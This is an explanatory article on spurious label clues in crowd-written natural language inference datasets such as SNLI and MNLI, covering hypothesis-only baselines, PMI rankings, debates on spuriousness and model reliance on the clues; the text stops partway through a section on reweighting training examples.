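# Spurious regularities in crowd-sourced natural language inference datasets, and whether fine-tuning on challenge data fixes them

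## What is natural language inference, and how were its large datasets made?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A person or program takes the premise as true and picks one of three labels: *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* if the premise rules it out, and *neutral* if neither is true.

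Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, gives an example with the premise "A woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog". The hypothesis "A woman is on the phone" follows from it. "A woman is sleeping" contradicts it, given the background knowledge that people don't hold phone conversations while asleep. "A woman is walking her dog" is labeled neutral, though a strict reader might object that a woman who is standing is not walking, and such disagreements are common.

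In logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world where the premise is true. Researchers on language technology have rarely if ever tested programs against that standard, according to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019). Natural language inference (NLI) uses a looser definition, which comes from the first public competition in the task. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini ran it for PASCAL, a European research network, and described it in the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). They said that a text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from the text, given ordinary background knowledge. For example, one text reports that a shootout in May 1993 killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. The organisers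 marked the pair as true, though they conceded that he might have been badly wounded and died in 1994. An NLI label therefore records what readers conclude, not the result of a formal proof.

The organisers wanted such a task for a practical reason. A program that answers the question "What does Peugeot manufacture?" has to recognise that a sentence about a visit to Peugeot's car factory entails that Peugeot manufactures cars. Summarising and information retrieval require similar judgements, so a single test of inference could cover all three. The organisers called the task recognising textual entailment, and many papers still use that name interchangeably with natural language inference.

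### From expert-made tests to half a million pairs

The early datasets were small and carefully made. In the mid-1990s a group of linguists wrote FraCaS, a collection of about 350 problems under nine headings such as plurals, comparatives and quantifiers (words like "every" and "most"). The answers were yes, no and don't know. PASCAL's 2005 competition had 567 pairs for development and 800 for testing, mostly from news text, with only two labels, true and false. A second annotator judged every pair without knowing its context, and the two annotators agreed on roughly 80%. The organisers discarded the disputed pairs and a further 13% that looked controversial, about a third of the material in total. Most competing systems got between 50% and 60% of the test pairs right, while answering "true" every time would have got 50%. The competition became a regular event. According to *Grounded Textual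 Entailment* (2018), its organisers split the "false" pairs into contradictions and unknowns in 2008, giving the three labels used today.

A few hundred pairs are enough to test a program but not to train a neural network, which has to learn everything it uses from examples. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) to provide enough training data, and described it in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. SNLI has 570,152 pairs, about a hundred times as many as any comparable resource at the time. They also objected that the best recent dataset, SICK, which had 4,500 training pairs, was partly generated by rule and contained spurious patterns as a result, so they had people write every sentence in SNLI.

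*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) sorts ten NLI datasets by how they were made. For some, researchers had automatically converted, or "recast", existing data into pairs of premise and hypothesis. For others, they had asked people to judge ready-made pairs. SNLI and its successor MNLI were the only two for which people had written the hypotheses on request, and they were by far the largest.

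### How crowd workers wrote the pairs

The premises of SNLI are photo captions, about 160,000 of them from an existing collection called Flickr30k. Captions were plentiful, and they also made it clearer whether two sentences concerned the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences about a sinking boat, one set in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they concern the same boat, and are neutral otherwise. Two captions for one photograph have to concern the same scene, which settles most such cases.

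A worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a photo's caption but not the photo. The worker had to write three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. The instructions gave the example caption "Two dogs are running through a field", with the new captions "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possibly true), and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false). Workers entered each new caption in a separate box that determined its label, so the method produced equal numbers of sentences for each label.

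About 2,500 workers wrote some 230 hypotheses each on average. A page of guidance warned them not to reuse one sentence for many captions, as a few had done. Bowman and colleagues noticed that the hypotheses tended to be as short as possible while still allowing a clear judgement. They averaged 8.3 words, compared with 14.1 for the premises.

Bowman and colleagues then had about a tenth of the pairs checked. For each of these pairs, four other workers saw the premise and hypothesis without the writer's label, and each chose a label. After finding some random guessing in an early batch, Bowman and colleagues restricted this job to about 30 trusted workers. Every development and test pair was checked, but more than nine in ten of the training pairs carry only the label that the writer intended.

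Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) followed the same procedure to build the Multi-Genre corpus (MultiNLI or MNLI), which they described in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, published at a conference in 2018. They considered SNLI too narrow because captions describe visible scenes, so the corpus gives a model very few examples involving time, belief or possibility. They took premises from ten sources of American English, including telephone conversations, fiction, government documents, travel guides and the official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001, and adapted the instructions to each kind of text. A group of 387 workers wrote and checked the pairs. The two corpora compare as follows, according to figures from Bowman and colleagues and Williams and colleagues.

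| | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 550,152 | 392,702 |
| Development pairs | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Test pairs | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Source of premises | photo captions | ten genres of speech and writing |
| Mean length of premise, in words | 14.1 | 22.3 |
| Checked pairs with five identical labels | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Individual labels that match the gold label | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Checked pairs with no gold label | 2.0% | 1.8% |

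### Gold labels and disagreement

The gold label in the table is the one treated as correct in testing. A checked pair has five labels, one from its writer and four from other people, and any label with at least three votes becomes gold. Pairs without such a majority stay in the published files but are left out of the standard evaluation. A unanimous pair and a three-to-two pair count the same, and at least one person dissented on about four pairs in ten. In SNLI, agreement beyond chance was lowest for the neutral label, at 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for contradiction.

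A gold label chosen by only three of five annotators may change when more people label the pair. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (2020), Yixin Nie, Xiang Zhou and Mohit Bansal collected 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI pairs and 1,599 MNLI pairs whose gold label had won exactly three of five votes. The new workers had passed a test on easy pairs. The majority label changed in 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs, or 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets. In one pair, the premise describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original workers voted three to two for entailment, but 93 of the 100 new labels were neutral.

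More votes do not always settle the label, though, and another of these pairs split exactly fifty-fifty. To test whether such splits are just carelessness, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had about 50 people rate each of 496 pairs on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. Noise would scatter the ratings around a single value, but for 20% of the pairs they formed two sizeable clusters; people were reading the sentences in two different ways. Across the dataset, models that allowed for more than one cluster also tended to predict held-out ratings better. In a further experiment, disagreement went up when raters saw a whole paragraph of context.

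The last few points of accuracy on these datasets are of little use for comparing models. Nie and colleagues found that the models they tested were about 90% accurate on the pairs where people agreed most and about 50% accurate where people agreed least, so an improvement near the top of the scale may only reflect luck in matching the majority label on pairs where the vote was close. Disagreement does not explain a model's errors on pairs whose label nobody doubts.

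### Models, training and tests

Four kinds of model recur in the research on these datasets. The decomposable attention model (DA) treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words. It matches each word of one sentence with the most relevant words of the other, compares the matches and adds up the results. ESIM, the enhanced sequential inference model, also matches words across the two sentences, but first runs each sentence through a recurrent network, which processes words one after another and so registers their order. *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016) reported that ESIM's accuracy on SNLI was 88.0%. BERT is a larger network that Google researchers first trained to fill in missing words in a large amount of ordinary text, and that others then adapt to a particular task such as NLI. Autoregressive large language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, learn to predict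 the next word of a text from the words before it, and can be given an NLI problem as a question in plain English. The datasets have stayed in use longer than most of the early models. *SHALA-LLM* (2026), a paper on training large language models with ambiguous labels, uses SNLI and MNLI pairs with the hundred votes per pair that Nie and colleagues collected.

All these models have adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a model for NLI, a program repeatedly gives it labelled sentence pairs, measures how far its output is from the correct label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This procedure does not specify how the model should get from the sentences to the label, so the model can learn any regularity that reduces the error. Fine-tuning applies the same process to a model that has already been trained, using a chosen set of examples. BERT's initial training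 does not use entailment labels, and fine-tuning on labelled pairs turns it into an NLI model. Researchers can also fine-tune a finished NLI model on a few more examples of a particular kind.

Researchers then run the model on a test set, which consists of pairs kept out of training, and report its accuracy, the percentage of gold labels it reproduces. They use a development set in the same way while they are still working on the model. Usually the test set comes from the same source as the training data, which makes the test in-distribution. A test on data from elsewhere is out-of-distribution, and accuracy can be much lower. In the experiments of Williams and colleagues, ESIM scored 86.7% on SNLI's test set after training on SNLI, but 60.7% after training on MNLI instead.

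MNLI also tests how well models generalise to new genres. Only five of its ten genres appear in the training data. Half of the test pairs, called "matched", come from those five, and the "mismatched" half come from the other five. ESIM scored 72.3% on the matched pairs and 72.1% on the mismatched, so it generalised very well across genres. However, only the premises in the mismatched pairs come from unfamiliar sources. One pool of workers wrote the hypotheses for both halves, with much the same instructions, so any habits those workers had will appear in both.

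A challenge set targets one phenomenon, or one shortcut that researchers suspect models use. Poliak recalls an older distinction between test corpora, which researchers draw from existing text, whatever it contains, and test suites, which they construct so that each item isolates one feature of language. Challenge sets descend from test suites such as FraCaS. To test whether a model is sensitive to word order, for example, a researcher might pair "The dog chased the cat" with "The cat chased the dog". The basic DA model cannot distinguish that pair from a sentence paired with itself, however well it does on ordinary test data.

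By 2018, the best system labelled 89.3% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, according to figures from Poliak and colleagues. A single human worker's label matches the gold label 89.0% of the time, and even that figure is inflated, because the worker's own vote helped decide the gold label. By this measure, models had caught up with the people who made the test. But the same crowd, following the same instructions, had also produced the training data, and *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that the hypotheses they wrote contain clues to the label. It is therefore unclear what a high test score shows.

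## How much of the label can be read from the hypothesis alone?

An NLI label describes the relation between a premise and a hypothesis, so a program that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by training fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier, on the hypotheses and labels of SNLI and MNLI, without the premises. FastText treats a text as a collection of single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It correctly predicted 67.0% of SNLI's test labels, 53.9% of MNLI's matched test labels and 52.3% of its mismatched ones. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%, 35.4% and 35.2%, respectively.

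Part of that 67% is luck, since random guessing would get about a third of the labels right. To correct roughly for this, suppose the classifier can determine the label from some hypotheses and guesses at random among the three labels for the rest. It would need to determine the label for about half of SNLI's hypotheses to score 67%, and for about three in ten of MNLI's to score 53.9%. Real classifiers usually assign one label a higher probability without ruling out the others, so these figures only give a sense of scale.

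The classifier's accuracy was only 1.6 points lower on the mismatched pairs than on the matched pairs. The two sets take their premises from different genres, but the same workers wrote the hypotheses for both. The classifier therefore seems to have learned mostly how these workers write, and very little about any particular genre.

A classifier that ignores the premise is called a hypothesis-only baseline, and its score depends on which model is used. On SNLI, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) reports 61.6% for ELECTRA-Small, a compact relative of BERT that reached 89.4% when it also saw the premise. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024) reports 72% for BERT. Any such score is a minimum for how much of the label can be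 read from the hypothesis, because a better classifier might find clues that this one missed.

### Ten datasets compared

Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, with a recurrent network that read only the hypothesis. The table gives accuracy on the test sets, except for MNLI, where they used the matched development set because the test labels were not public.

| Dataset | How it was made | Pairs | Hypothesis-only | Majority baseline | Gain in points |
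|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | converted from other data | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| SPR | converted from other data | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% | 21 |
| FN+ | converted from other data | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% | 4 |
| ADD-1 | people judged ready-made pairs | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% | 0 |
| SciTail | people judged ready-made pairs | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% | 7 |
| SICK | people judged ready-made pairs | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% | 0 |
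| MPE | people judged ready-made pairs | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0 |
| JOCI | people judged ready-made pairs | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% | 5 |
| SNLI | people wrote hypotheses on request | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% | 35 |
| MNLI | people wrote hypotheses on request | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% | 20 |

SNLI has by far the largest gain, and MNLI is roughly level with SPR. Poliak and colleagues saw no clear trend by method of construction, and SPR is another reason to be cautious about blaming the practice of asking people to write hypotheses. Its hypotheses state some property of a participant in an event, such as being sentient. The classifier beat the best published result on SPR, which was 80.6%. It correctly guessed that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false. A reader could make the same guesses from general knowledge, without learning any quirk of the people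 who made the data.

A program made the FN+ hypotheses by replacing words with supposed paraphrases, which sometimes produced nonsense such as "That is the way the system creations". Bad grammar was apparently a clue that a hypothesis was not entailed. Poliak and colleagues read 200 of the sentences and found that 88% of the hypotheses the classifier had correctly marked as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly marked as not entailed.

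On the four datasets with no gain, the classifier gave every pair the most common label. These are also the four smallest datasets, so it may have had too few examples to learn from. Earlier research, cited by Gururangan and colleagues, had found that negation helps to predict the label in SICK, but the hypothesis-only classifier did not beat the baseline there. The evidence that the clues are weak is better for MPE, because few of its words are strongly associated with one label. A score at the baseline is generally weak evidence that a dataset has no clues, particularly if the dataset is small.

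### What the clues are

The quickest way to write something definitely false about a photo is to deny what the caption describes, so words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are strong signs of contradiction. In Román Jaimes's counts for SNLI's training data, "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in a contradiction. Another easy way is to describe an activity that rules out the one in the caption. Captions usually describe somebody doing something, so saying that the person is sleeping contradicts almost any of them, and 86% of the 3,737 occurrences of "is sleeping" are in contradictions. "Naked" contradicts any description of clothes. "Cat" probably signals contradiction because so many of the photos are of dogs.

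Workers made the caption vaguer to write something definitely true. They changed "dog" to "animal", "guitar" to "instrument" and "beach" to "outdoors", and replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least". They also removed gender by changing "man" or "woman" to "person" or "human". The phrase "a human" occurs 1,236 times, 93% of them in entailments, and "is outdoors" occurs 1,554 times, 88% of them in entailments.

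To write a neutral hypothesis, workers had to add a plausible detail that the caption left open. They added adjectives ("tall", "sad"), superlatives ("first", "favorite"), and reasons or purposes, often with "because" or "to". Of the 403 hypotheses containing "on vacation", 92% are neutral. Hypotheses containing "a human" are usually labeled entailment, but practically all of the 587 containing "tall human" are neutral.

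Phrases predict the label better than single words. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, searched the hypotheses for patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed between them, that went with one label more than half the time. A classifier that saw only these patterns scored 64.4% on SNLI and 52.9% on MNLI's matched pairs, compared with 60.2% and 49.8% when it saw only single words. It did nearly as well as fastText, which saw the whole hypothesis and scored 67.2% and 53.7%. The strongest patterns were weaker in MNLI than in SNLI, especially for entailment, where the best one predicted the label 72% of the time, compared with 96% in SNLI.

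No single clue accounts for much of the total. "Nobody is" occurs in about 0.3% of SNLI's training hypotheses, or 1% of the contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues point out that even the most predictive words are not very frequent, so workers must have had many different shortcuts. Contradictions seem to be the easiest to spot. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that a hypothesis-only model's average confidence was 0.84 for contradiction, 0.62 for neutral and 0.58 for entailment.

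Hypothesis length also helps predict the label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailments have 7 or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailments, compared with a third expected by chance. This is consistent with workers writing entailments by deleting words from the caption and neutral hypotheses by adding detail. The same length pattern appears in MNLI, but it is weaker.

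### The example in the instructions

Some of these shortcuts may have come from SNLI's instructions. In their example about two dogs running through a field, the entailed sentence replaces the dogs with animals and the field with "outdoors", and drops the number. The neutral sentence adds a purpose, "to catch a stick", and the contradiction puts the pets on a couch. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most closely associated with entailment. In a longer version of their study, Proebsting and Poliak list "couch" among common give-away words, and 81% of its occurrences are in contradictions.

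Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers, but the evidence from SNLI is circumstantial. A worker in a hurry could change "dogs" to "animals" without any prompting, and putting someone on a couch is an obvious way to contradict a premise set outdoors. A proper test would collect data with and without the example and compare the results.

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) made such a comparison for two datasets in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, a study of 14 crowd-written benchmarks, most of them for question answering and none for NLI. In each benchmark, they identified the most common word pattern in the examples shown to workers. On average, this pattern appeared in 73% of those examples and about 61% of what the workers then wrote. In one set of questions about the duration of events, every example used "how long", and so did 88% of the collected questions,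 though workers could have written "for how much time" instead. The pattern was substantially rarer in the two datasets they tested without examples. Examples in instructions can shape what workers write, but the study doesn't measure how much of the pattern in SNLI came from its one example.

### Measuring how strongly a word points to a label

To rank the words, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word $w$ and a class $c$ occur together with how often they would do so if they had nothing to do with each other:

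$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $p(w)$ turns this into $\log\big(p(c\mid w)/p(c)\big)$, where $p(c\mid w)$ is the share of the word's occurrences that belong to the class. PMI is zero if the word doesn't change the probability of the class, and positive if it makes the class more likely.

Suppose a word occurs in 100 hypotheses, 95 of them contradictions, in a dataset with three classes of equal size. Then $p(c\mid w)$ is 0.95 and $p(c)$ is 1/3, so the PMI is $\log 2.85$, or 1.05 with natural logarithms. A word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, has a PMI of $\log 3$, or 1.10, so it would rank above the first word even though one occurrence is very weak evidence of an association.

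Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this by add-100 smoothing, which adds 100 to each word's count for every label. The first word now has 195 contradictions out of 400, and its PMI falls to $\log 1.46$, or 0.38. The word that occurred once now has 101 out of 301, and its PMI falls to 0.007. A word as skewed as the first but much more common, with 9,500 contradictions in 10,000 hypotheses, barely changes, from 1.05 to 1.03. With this much smoothing, only words that are both skewed and fairly common stay at the top.

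Román Jaimes started from a different measure, local mutual information, which multiplies $\log\big(p(c\mid w)/p(c)\big)$ by the number of times the phrase occurs with the class. For contradiction in SNLI, this puts "in the" at the top because it occurs 33,127 times, though only 42% of those occurrences are in contradictions. Román Jaimes therefore multiplied by the logarithm of the count instead, which moved "nobody is" into first place and removed "in the" from the top 15. On this view "in the" is noise, though other researchers would count it as an artefact.

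### When is a regularity spurious?

Some patterns that give away the label reflect valid inferences. "Animal" follows from "dog", and a model that failed to learn this would be worse at inference. Gururangan and colleagues considered deleting the predictable examples from the training data, but worried that this would remove genuine inferences and could create new clues. For example, deleting all the contradictions that contain "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels. The problem is that some kinds of example are too common, even though each example is correct on its own.

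Still, the inference from "dog" to "animal" needs a word from each sentence, while the clue needs only "animal". Suppose the premise is that two dogs are asleep in a kitchen and the hypothesis is that the animals are outdoors. A program that has only learned to associate "animals" and "outdoors" with entailment will get this wrong, but one that compares the sentences will not.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) took a much stricter position in *Competency Problems*. They argued that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in any task meant to test language understanding. Their main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. Most reviews that contain it are favourable, but in their view that is a fact about how reviewers use the word. Someone who understands English can also interpret "not amazing" and sarcasm. They define a competency problem as one in which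 each label is equally likely given any single feature, such as the presence of a word. With three labels, each label would have a probability of one third given any word in the vocabulary.

Gardner and colleagues also modelled how human habits produce departures from this ideal. In their model, a person draws examples from a perfectly balanced supply with two labels. When a certain word appears with the "wrong" label, the person discards the example with probability $r$ and draws again. The favoured label then makes up $1/(2-r)$ of the surviving examples with that word, which is a half when there is no bias and two thirds when $r$ is 0.5. They do not suggest that anyone writes data this way, only that the result looks similar. The share does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more examples from the same biased process does not reduce the skew, though it makes the skew easier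 to detect.

To detect it, they used a standard test for proportions:

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the word occurs, $\hat p$ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and $p_0$ is the share expected without bias, which is 1/3 for SNLI. The invented word with 95 contradictions in 100 occurrences has a $z$ of about 13. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI at a significance level of 0.01, divided by the number of words (the Bonferroni correction), which puts the threshold at a $z$ of about 5.

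A common word can pass this test with a very mild skew. A word that occurs 10,000 times passes with 36% contradictions, though its unsmoothed PMI is only 0.08. The formula gives a $z$ of about 33 for "in the", which Román Jaimes treated as noise. In SNLI, Gardner and colleagues found many more skewed words than a ranking by PMI would suggest. The words "for" and "to" gave the strongest evidence for the neutral label, and "there" gave the strongest evidence for entailment.

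A high $z$ shows that a skew is real, but the skew may still be too small to matter. Gardner and colleagues found some evidence that it does matter. They gave a trained SNLI model one-word inputs and, for each label, compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ to the 50 with the lowest. The model's probability for the label was on average 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-$z$ words. They concede that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how a model treats the same words in a sentence.

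#### Does changing the word change the label?

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objected that this definition treats two different kinds of correlation alike. If reviewers tend to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in the review "the pizza was amazing" predict a favourable verdict. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" would usually leave the verdict unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" would reverse it. Counterfactual invariance means that the label would stay the same if a word were different, as with "pizza".

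A word can therefore predict the label without affecting it. Eisenstein showed that the reverse is also possible. Suppose that reviewers write "is great", "isn't great", "is terrible" and "isn't terrible" equally often. Half the reviews with "great" are then favourable, as are half of those with "isn't", so neither word alone predicts the verdict, even though changing either one flips it. Gardner and colleagues' condition holds only when the data are balanced this evenly, and real text almost never is. Eisenstein recommends focusing on words that predict the label even though changing them would not change it. Identifying these words requires knowledge of the task, because statistics computed from the data alone are not enough.

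This works well for pizza but less well for NLI, where changing almost any important word in the hypothesis can change the label. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give the example of a premise about a differential that compounds to a large sum over time. The hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise, but it wouldn't if "not" were removed. A model has to use "not" to get the label right, even though the word is one of the best-known artefacts in NLI.

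Joshi and colleagues describe such cases with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the word were replaced. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. They define a word's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. The name of a director in a film review scores low on both, and a model should ignore it. A negation word such as "not" in NLI is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a model should use it, but only together with the rest of the two sentences. This seems to describe the NLI clues better than the blanket rule does, but estimating either probability requires someone to judge what the label would have been for a sentence that is not in the dataset.

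#### Can balancing remove the clues?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accepted that single words can mislead a model, but criticised the obvious remedy of adding or removing examples until no word favours any label. They imagined a training set of four reviews, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set is balanced. But a model can memorise the four phrases without learning what the words mean. It will then label "not very good" as positive, because that contains "very good".

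The next step would be to balance pairs of words too. In this example, each of the four phrases would then have to appear equally often with both labels, which would leave nothing to learn. Balancing every combination of words in longer texts has the same effect. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing could remove the clues and keep the useful information. The pairs "a human" and "tall human" in SNLI suggest that the problem with pairs also arises in practice.

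Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that removing every correlation is desirable. Writers leave much unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with default assumptions, for example that people are happy when they receive a gift. This is especially true of NLI, where the labels depend on such background knowledge. A dataset that balanced away all these defaults would test something else. They suggest adding more contexts such as negation and sarcasm to the training data, letting models decline to answer, and relying less on fine-tuning with very large datasets. They grant that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can help models generalise.

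The disagreement extends beyond NLI. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed papers on the subject and found that very few relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, it failed on new data, a human would not use it, or it was harmful. These criteria can conflict. The link between "sleeping" and contradiction is irrelevant to inference, and no careful reader would use it, but it still holds on new data written by the same workers, so SNLI's own test set does not reveal the problem.

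In NLI, researchers can avoid much of this dispute by changing the premise while keeping the hypothesis the same. Román Jaimes gives the example of the hypothesis "A tall human standing". It is neutral if the premise mentions only a man standing in front of a class, but an entailment if the premise also says that the man is tall. A model that has understood the sentences will change its answer, whatever one calls the link between "tall human" and the neutral label.

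### Hypotheses written by language models

Hypotheses written by large language models also contain clues to the label, so hurried crowd workers are not the only source of them. Proebsting and Poliak gave the instructions for SNLI's workers to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and had each write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. They then trained BERT on each set of hypotheses without the premises. It scored 96% on GPT-4's hypotheses, 91% on Llama 2's and 86% on Mistral 7B's, compared with 72% on the human ones.

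Wrong labels do not explain this. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source by hand and agreed with 94% of the labels for GPT-4 and 93% for SNLI, though only 84% for Mistral. GPT-4's hypotheses usually fit their labels but were extremely repetitive. For a premise about two women hiking in the wilderness, GPT-4 wrote as a contradiction that two women are swimming in a pool. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, over a fifth of the total.

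Many of the clues resemble the human ones. The models also used generic words such as "person" and "outdoors" for entailment, added intentions and relationships for neutral, and used negation or an incompatible activity for contradiction. A BERT classifier trained on the human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on new human ones. As far as Proebsting and Poliak could tell, the models were not simply reproducing SNLI from memory. The models' hypotheses shared few words with the human versions for the same premise and label, and a manual review found that they usually differed in meaning too.

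The clues in the machine-written datasets, however, are concentrated in fewer words. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, trained a simple classifier that used only the ten most informative words in each dataset. It scored over 60% on all three machine-written sets but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI. The clues in SNLI are spread over a much larger vocabulary, presumably because some 2,500 people with different habits wrote the sentences.

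Some of the words that give away the label came from the prompt. "Someone" occurs in the prompt's example of a neutral hypothesis, and all 4,092 of Llama's hypotheses with that word are neutral. "Couch" occurs in the example of a contradiction, and it is a sign of contradiction in Mistral's hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues suspected the same effect in SNLI's workers. All three models date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak deliberately used their output unfiltered, so newer models or more careful prompts may do better. Still, the results show that replacing crowd workers with language models is not enough to remove the clues.

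A dataset without strong clues in its hypotheses may be possible. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which tests knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two language models scored 21% to 29% from the hypothesis alone, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing, and 77% to 88% with the premise. These are F1 scores, which penalise a model for neglecting any label, and a model that always gave the same answer would score about 17% if the classes were equal. The low scores suggest an absence of strong clues only if the models had been trained on hypotheses from the same dataset, as fastText was for SNLI, because a model that has never seen them has had no chance to learn their peculiarities.

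## Do trained models rely on these regularities?

A hypothesis-only baseline shows that a dataset contains clues to the label. It doesn't show whether a model that reads both sentences uses those clues, because the baseline is a different model with different input. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) draws the same distinction. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, illustrate it with a person who learns a task from examples that contain a giveaway. If the teacher hides the rest of each example, the learner can only use the giveaway, but a learner who sees the whole example may still learn to do the task properly.

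### Easy and Hard test pairs

Gururangan and colleagues looked for signs that models rely on these regularities by dividing the test sets in two. They called a pair Easy if fastText had labelled it correctly from the hypothesis alone, and Hard otherwise. They then trained DA, ESIM and a similar model called DIIN on both sentences in the usual way, and scored them on each group.

| Model | SNLI Easy | SNLI Hard | MNLI matched Easy | MNLI matched Hard |
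|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 92.4% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 92.6% | 71.3% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 93.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

ESIM was 21 points less accurate on SNLI's Hard pairs than on its Easy ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts in the hypothesis, and they attributed most of the models' success to the Easy pairs. However, Easy pairs make up 67% of SNLI's test set, so they would supply most of the correct answers anyway, and they supply only about 72% of ESIM's. FastText scores 0% on the Hard pairs by definition, so ESIM's 71.3% on them must come from something fastText didn't use. This is probably mostly the premise, though ESIM may also have used clues in the hypothesis that fastText missed.

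Hard pairs may also be harder for reasons unrelated to clues. A worker who wrote that nobody is outdoors probably produced a clear contradiction as well as a predictable one, and pairs with less typical wording may need subtler judgement. The evidence is mixed. *Grounded Textual Entailment* reports a manual check of 527 SNLI test pairs, 176 of them Hard. Wrong gold labels were, if anything, rarer among the Hard pairs, affecting 10% of the contradictions compared with 16% in the whole sample. An automatic count over the full test set found antonyms in 10% of Hard pairs and 9% of all pairs, and similarly small differences in pronouns and verb tenses. These results would not explain a difference of 21 points, but such counts miss much of what makes a pair difficult.

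A newer result suggests that difficulty does matter. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) tested several models on 276 Easy and 285 Hard pairs from SNLI. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, was fine-tuned for NLI and scored 98.9% on the Easy pairs and 83.1% on the Hard ones. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model without such fine-tuning, scored 96.3% and 85.6%. Since GPT-4o's accuracy also fell, by 11 points, much of RoBERTa's 16-point drop may be due to the difficulty of the pairs themselves. But GPT-4o's training data may well have included SNLI from the web, in which case it could have learned the clues too.

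#### Taking the clues out of the training data

It is more informative to change the training data so that the hypothesis no longer reveals the label, then test on the same pairs as before. Because the difficulty of the test pairs hasn't changed, a smaller difference between Easy and Hard should reflect less use of the clues.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, did this by giving each training example a weight. They first had BERT estimate $P(y\mid h)$, the probability of the correct label $y$ given only the hypothesis $h$, and then set the weight to

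$$w=\frac{1}{(1-\epsilon)\,P(y\mid h)+\epsilon}$$

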